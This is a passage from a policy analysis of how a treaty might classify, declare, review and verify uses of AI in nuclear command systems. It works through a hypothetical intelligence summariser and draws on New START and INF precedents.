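Drafters can also reduce the problem. Resolution 80/23 demands human control until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, so governments that reject the weapons could vote for it without accepting them. A treaty could similarly state that its controls neither grant a right to use AI nor certify that a use is safe. It could copy the 2024 American rule that an agency must show that AI suits a task better than the alternatives before using it. The operator's screen could show the approval as a restriction, such as "do not use with less than two hours to check".

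The controls would not help if they were only for show. If a state approved all 60 applications it received over five years, its critics would have good reason to call the process a rubber stamp.

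## Declaring, checking and reclassifying systems

A state that classified its own AI systems in private could approve every use, and nobody outside would know. A treaty would need a procedure that lets other governments see how a state classified its systems without helping them attack its nuclear forces. No state has agreed to such a procedure for AI. The illustrative procedure below borrows from nuclear arms control where possible.

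### One summariser, classified twice

Suppose a country's nuclear headquarters uses a language model to condense forty intelligence reports into one page each morning. Classifying this system would take five steps.

1. Inventory. An office in the defence ministry asks every unit that works with nuclear forces what AI it uses, and checks the answers against purchase records and network accounts, because people forget to mention the chatbot they use for drafting. For each use, it records what the software reads, who sees the output, what those people can order and how little time they might have.
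2. Test. The page reaches a nuclear function, and an error in it could change a judgement. But staff have three hours before the briefing to compare it with the original reports, and nobody gives an irreversible order because of it. The use is ancillary, at the strictest level of control because people have only hours to catch a mistake.
3. Declaration. The state sends the other parties a short entry describing the use in general terms.
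4. Questions. A rival asks whether "intelligence reports" include anything from the missile-warning centre. The state replies that they include the centre's weekly review but no live data.
5. Review. Eight months later, officers complain that the page is out of date by breakfast. An engineer proposes to connect the summariser to the warning centre's live data.

The connection would not change the software. But during an attack, the page would describe missiles in flight to people who had minutes to act and no time to open the original data. The answer to question 3 would change to no, and the treaty would prohibit the use.

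The review has to happen before the engineer makes the connection. A state could ensure this by barring network administrators from granting access to warning data without a reference number from the classification office. It could then refuse the request, or give the summariser the previous day's warning log, which would keep the use ancillary.

The declaration might look like this.

| What the state declares | What it keeps secret |
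|---|---|
| Function: intelligence | Which office uses it, and where |
| Input: finished reports, no live sensor data | The reports and their sources |
| Readers: staff who cannot change an alert level | Their names and number |
| Shortest time to check: more than two hours | The briefing timetable |
| Model: general-purpose, shared with 11 other offices | The supplier, version and known faults |
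| Class: ancillary, with the strictest controls | Test results |

The categories have to be broad enough to protect secrets but narrow enough to be informative. A time category of "less than a day" would be useless because it would cover both three hours and three minutes.

### Changes that should reopen a case

Five kinds of change should make the state classify a use again.

| Change | Example with the summariser | Record that would reveal it |
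|---|---|---|
| New data source | It starts reading live warning data | Access permissions |
| New user | The page goes to the leader as well as to staff | Distribution list |
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Software version log |
| Shorter decision time | The briefing moves from three hours after the page to 20 minutes | Timings from exercises |
| Power to act | It can send its page as an alert | Tool permissions |

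A shorter decision time is the easiest change to miss because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. As staff leave, briefings move earlier or a rival deploys faster missiles, the time available can gradually fall from three hours to one. A yearly review would catch some of these changes even if nobody reported them.

There may be too many new versions to review each one in full. If a state has 60 declared uses and suppliers update the models every month, that would mean 720 full reviews a year. The state could instead run each new version on a standard set of test documents, and hold a full review only if the answers changed noticeably or the use was close to what the treaty bans. It would have to replace some of the documents regularly, or suppliers might tune their models to pass.

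### When one model serves many offices

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Chinese military adapted a publicly available language model from Meta into a tool for intelligence analysis and decision support. Because a student could use the same model for homework, states should classify each deployment, meaning the model together with the data it reads, the tools it controls and the people who receive its output.

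But a register that lists only separate deployments can miss how they depend on each other. Suppose the twelve offices in the declaration share one model on a classified network. The headquarters treats its summariser as ancillary partly because the imagery office writes its own assessment before the briefing. Then the imagery office starts drafting that assessment with the shared model. The summariser, its data and its readers are the same as before, but the assessment is no longer an independent check on it.

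The register should therefore also be searchable by model, so that when one office starts using a model, the cases of the offices that rely on that office are reopened. Twelve offices form 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 pairs in which one might be checking the other. That is too many for an official to track, but a simple database could flag the pairs that share a model.

Giving each office its own copy would make it harder for one office's data to reach another, or for an intruder to corrupt all twelve at once, but identical copies would still make the same mistakes.

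A shared chatbot also makes it easy to slip from an ancillary use into a prohibited one. A warning-centre officer with an account could paste in a live alert and ask what it means, without an engineer connecting anything. The safest rule would keep the chatbot off every computer in the warning centre, and inspectors could at least look for it there.

### Who would decide

If each state classified its own systems, it could act quickly and keep its secrets, but nobody would correct a lenient answer.

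The most useful precedent for a shared decision is the Bilateral Consultative Commission of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The commission had to meet at least twice a year in Geneva, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. It could resolve questions about compliance and about how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapons. It could also change technical details in the treaty's Protocol if the changes did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations.

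Much of the Bilateral Consultative Commission's work was routine. Missiles transmit data, called telemetry, during test flights, and the commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set how many of the previous year's launches the two countries would exchange telemetry on. An agreement signed the same day (US Department of Defense, 2012) covered demonstrations connected with reading the recordings and referred any ambiguities to the commission. An AI commission could work similarly, with a yearly review and demonstrations of disputed tools.

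States could also make unresolved ambiguities public. In its yearly report on New START, the US State Department (2025) had to certify that Russia's procedures for converting or eliminating weapons left no ambiguity that could defeat the treaty's purpose, or list the procedures that were still unclear. A similar list of unclear AI classifications would put some pressure on a state that gave vague answers.

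The limit on changing substantive rights would be a bigger obstacle for AI. A decision that a particular warning tool is prohibited affects what a state may do, so the commission couldn't treat it as a technical detail. Drafters could put the four-question test in the treaty and a list of worked examples in an annex that the commission may update. New START had a similar structure, with definitions in the Protocol rather than the main articles, as shown in the text reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*.

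Technical rulings can still become political. The consultative commission of an earlier treaty produced the 1997 agreements on missile-defence speeds. The US *Senate Executive Report 111-6* recounts that in 2000 the Russian parliament refused to let START II, a separate treaty on nuclear reductions, enter into force until the United States ratified those agreements. START II never entered into force.

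A commission also depends on relations between its members. WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start* reports that New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying it could not allow American inspections while NATO openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. The required data exchanges also stopped that year, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

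Any successor treaty may have to include China. In the Fox News article, a senior American official calls a treaty with "only one nuclear power" inappropriate. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That objection is weak against a treaty that classifies software and doesn't count warheads, though China may have other reasons to avoid declarations. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to the same Korea Times article.

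A technical panel could make the decision somewhat less political. Its engineers would be better than diplomats at judging whether a second model is an independent check. But they would need secret information that few governments would share with a foreign engineer. The panel could instead work from edited descriptions and give non-binding opinions, which would be most useful for common cases such as translation tools.

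An international body would have the broadest legitimacy and could include all nine nuclear-armed states. It would probably have the least access to the systems, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how far nuclear-weapon states can work on them with other countries. Su and colleagues note that some non-nuclear states suspect that talks on reducing nuclear risk help to normalise the weapons. The body could still keep the register and publish totals, such as how many uses each state had declared and how many it had reclassified.

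The most practical arrangement is for each state to classify its own uses and give reasons, with a commission to hear disputes. Since each member of the commission would have a veto, the treaty has to specify what happens when they disagree. If disputed uses had to stop, a rival could disable useful software just by challenging it, but if they could continue, a challenge would achieve little. A compromise would suspend only disputed uses that read live warning data or can send orders, and limit each state to a few challenges a year. New START similarly limited each side to 18 inspections a year.

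### The SS-20 and the SS-25

Arms control has dealt before with permitted and prohibited weapons that were hard to tell apart. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25, and the Soviet Union kept some SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. American officials worried that a closed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

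The SS-25 was the larger of the two missiles, so Fujimoto and Benz (2026) overstate the similarity when they call them externally identical in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The treaty's rule on such cases refers to a missile stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a banned one.

The solution was to measure neutrons. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so their radiation patterns differed. Inspectors could take readings without opening the canister or learning much about the warhead. The United States also stationed inspectors at the gates of the Votkinsk factory that assembled the SS-25.

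Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand, but these methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence. Even a perfect method could miss a prohibited system, because the summariser became prohibited through a new connection while its code stayed the same. Missile inspectors did not have this problem, since the number of warheads does not depend on who owns them.

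Software also changes much faster than missiles, and Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, warn that a state could update its software after inspectors leave. Two 24-hour inspections cover about half a per cent of a year. That may be enough for missiles, which take a long time to build and move, but it gives little assurance about a program that staff can replace in ten minutes.

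Continuous monitoring might help. A sealed device could regularly compute a hash of the software file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and report only whether the hash had changed. But the device could not rule out that another computer was doing the prohibited job, and a nuclear command would be unlikely to welcome a rival's electronics in its warning centre.

Monitoring chips would not solve the problem either, because a summariser can run on a single server. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) expresses cautious optimism about verifying AI rules through specialised chips, but its proposal concerns training large models on thousands of them.

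Inspectors would do better to examine what surrounds the software. They could trace the cables between an AI server and the warning displays, check that the satellite and radar screens were separate, and read the written procedures. They could also watch crews assess an invented attack with the AI switched off. Suppose a quarter of the crews can no longer do this in the declared time. If observers choose five crews at random from a large roster, the chance of finding at least one such crew is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent. The state would have to fix the roster beforehand, so that it couldn't send only its best crews. None of these checks would rule out a hidden cable or room.

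A treaty could also ban slightly more than it needs to because a broader rule is easier to check. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the United States could put conventional warheads on its ballistic missiles, but they counted towards the limit on nuclear warheads. Inspectors therefore could count warheads without determining which were nuclear. A comparable AI rule might ban all machine-learning models from the network that carries live warning displays. That rule would also exclude some useful noise filters that the four-question test would allow, and states that rely on them might refuse to sign.

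### What inspections and exchanges would give away

The more a state shows, the more an adversary learns about its weaknesses. Four measures would reveal different things.

| Measure | What a rival could learn about compliance | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Whether displays and networks in the room are separate | Layout, equipment and staffing |
| Demonstration on dummy data | How the tool presents evidence and doubt | Which inputs confuse it |
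| Exchange of doctrine | What officers must check before acting | How long the checks take |
| Incident notice | That an odd movement was a mistake | Which system failed |

Managed access means the host limits what inspectors can see but still lets them answer an agreed question. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, so the host would have to leave some screens on and load them with invented data.

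NTI's *New START Treaty* lists exhibitions of weapons among the treaty's verification measures. The nearest equivalent for software would be a demonstration on dummy data. The state could load 100 invented reports about two fictional countries, and the visitors could add ten of their own, including a false one. The visitors would then see whether staff could use the original reports to find the false one. Success would show that the declared check can work, but not that staff perform it every morning.

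The visitors might also learn roughly what sort of false report causes the model to make errors. The host could reduce this danger by demonstrating an older version, though the visitors would then learn less about the one in service. For a tool that processes secret intelligence, the danger may outweigh the benefit. It would be safer to start with a parts-forecasting tool.

Governments could exchange doctrine more easily. A government could tell its rivals that no commander may raise an alert on an AI output alone. The rivals couldn't verify the rule, but they could ask about an exercise or alert that seemed to contradict it. Details such as how long a check takes are more sensitive, because an adversary who knew that a check took eight minutes might plan an attack that would be over sooner.

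Incident notices have the strongest precedent. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises. The centres also carried New START data on missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A notice about AI could be short, for example "two submarine departures today result from a scheduling error". But a state could send a false notice to disguise real preparations, so the receiving government should treat it as one piece of evidence among others.

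### Whether an unverifiable ban is worth having

Critics of an unverifiable ban have a good example in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. Su and colleagues consider the access needed to verify AI limits in nuclear systems "practically impossible", even between cooperating states. If a government suspects that a rival is cheating and can't check, it has a reason to cheat as well.

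Scharre and Lamberth reach a similar conclusion from the history of arms control. They find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. States comply mainly because they fear the other side will respond in kind, which it can do only if it notices the violation. This deterrent would be especially weak for rules on AI in nuclear command, since an adversary probably couldn't observe violations.

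The same history raises a problem for the four-question test. Complete bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, have mostly held, but rules that allowed a weapon only in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarine warfare, broke down in wartime. The test is also conditional, since it can allow a tool on a quiet day and prohibit it in a crisis. Scharre and Lamberth note that the United States and the Soviet Union made some complicated treaties work, but those had only two parties and applied to weapons in peacetime.

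Drafters could reduce this weakness by banning a few kinds of AI outright, such as systems that originate or validate launch orders or change an alert level by themselves, and applying the test to everything else. This would fit the two-tier approach that Su and colleagues propose, in which states agree on general principles and then add adaptable measures for particular systems.

Cheating may also be less tempting than it was with germ weapons, because a warning model that nobody can check also endangers the leader who relies on it, while a secret weapon mainly endangers the enemy. The governments that feel weakest might still take the risk, as with automated launch.

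For less desperate governments, declarations could improve practice even if no rival could check them. To declare the summariser accurately, officials have to find it, record who uses it and sign the declaration. An engineer who wants to connect it to warning data then has to ask permission. Several people would have to keep quiet about a false declaration, and a parliamentary committee or an internal auditor might compare it with the purchase records. This depends on a state having such checks, and some nuclear-armed states have very few.

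Declarations could also prevent some misreadings. A government that knew its rival used software to schedule submarine departures might ask about two early departures before treating them as preparations for war. But a false declaration could reassure a government that ought to be worried. Each state should therefore keep its independent sensors and allow itself time to check, however good its rival's declarations look.

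Baker finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But early inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite them. An AI treaty that began with declarations would have the same weakness, and it might never acquire a measurement as good as counting neutrons. It could still start with the tools in missile-warning centres, where there is the least time to correct a mistake, and extend to other functions if the parties found the declarations useful.
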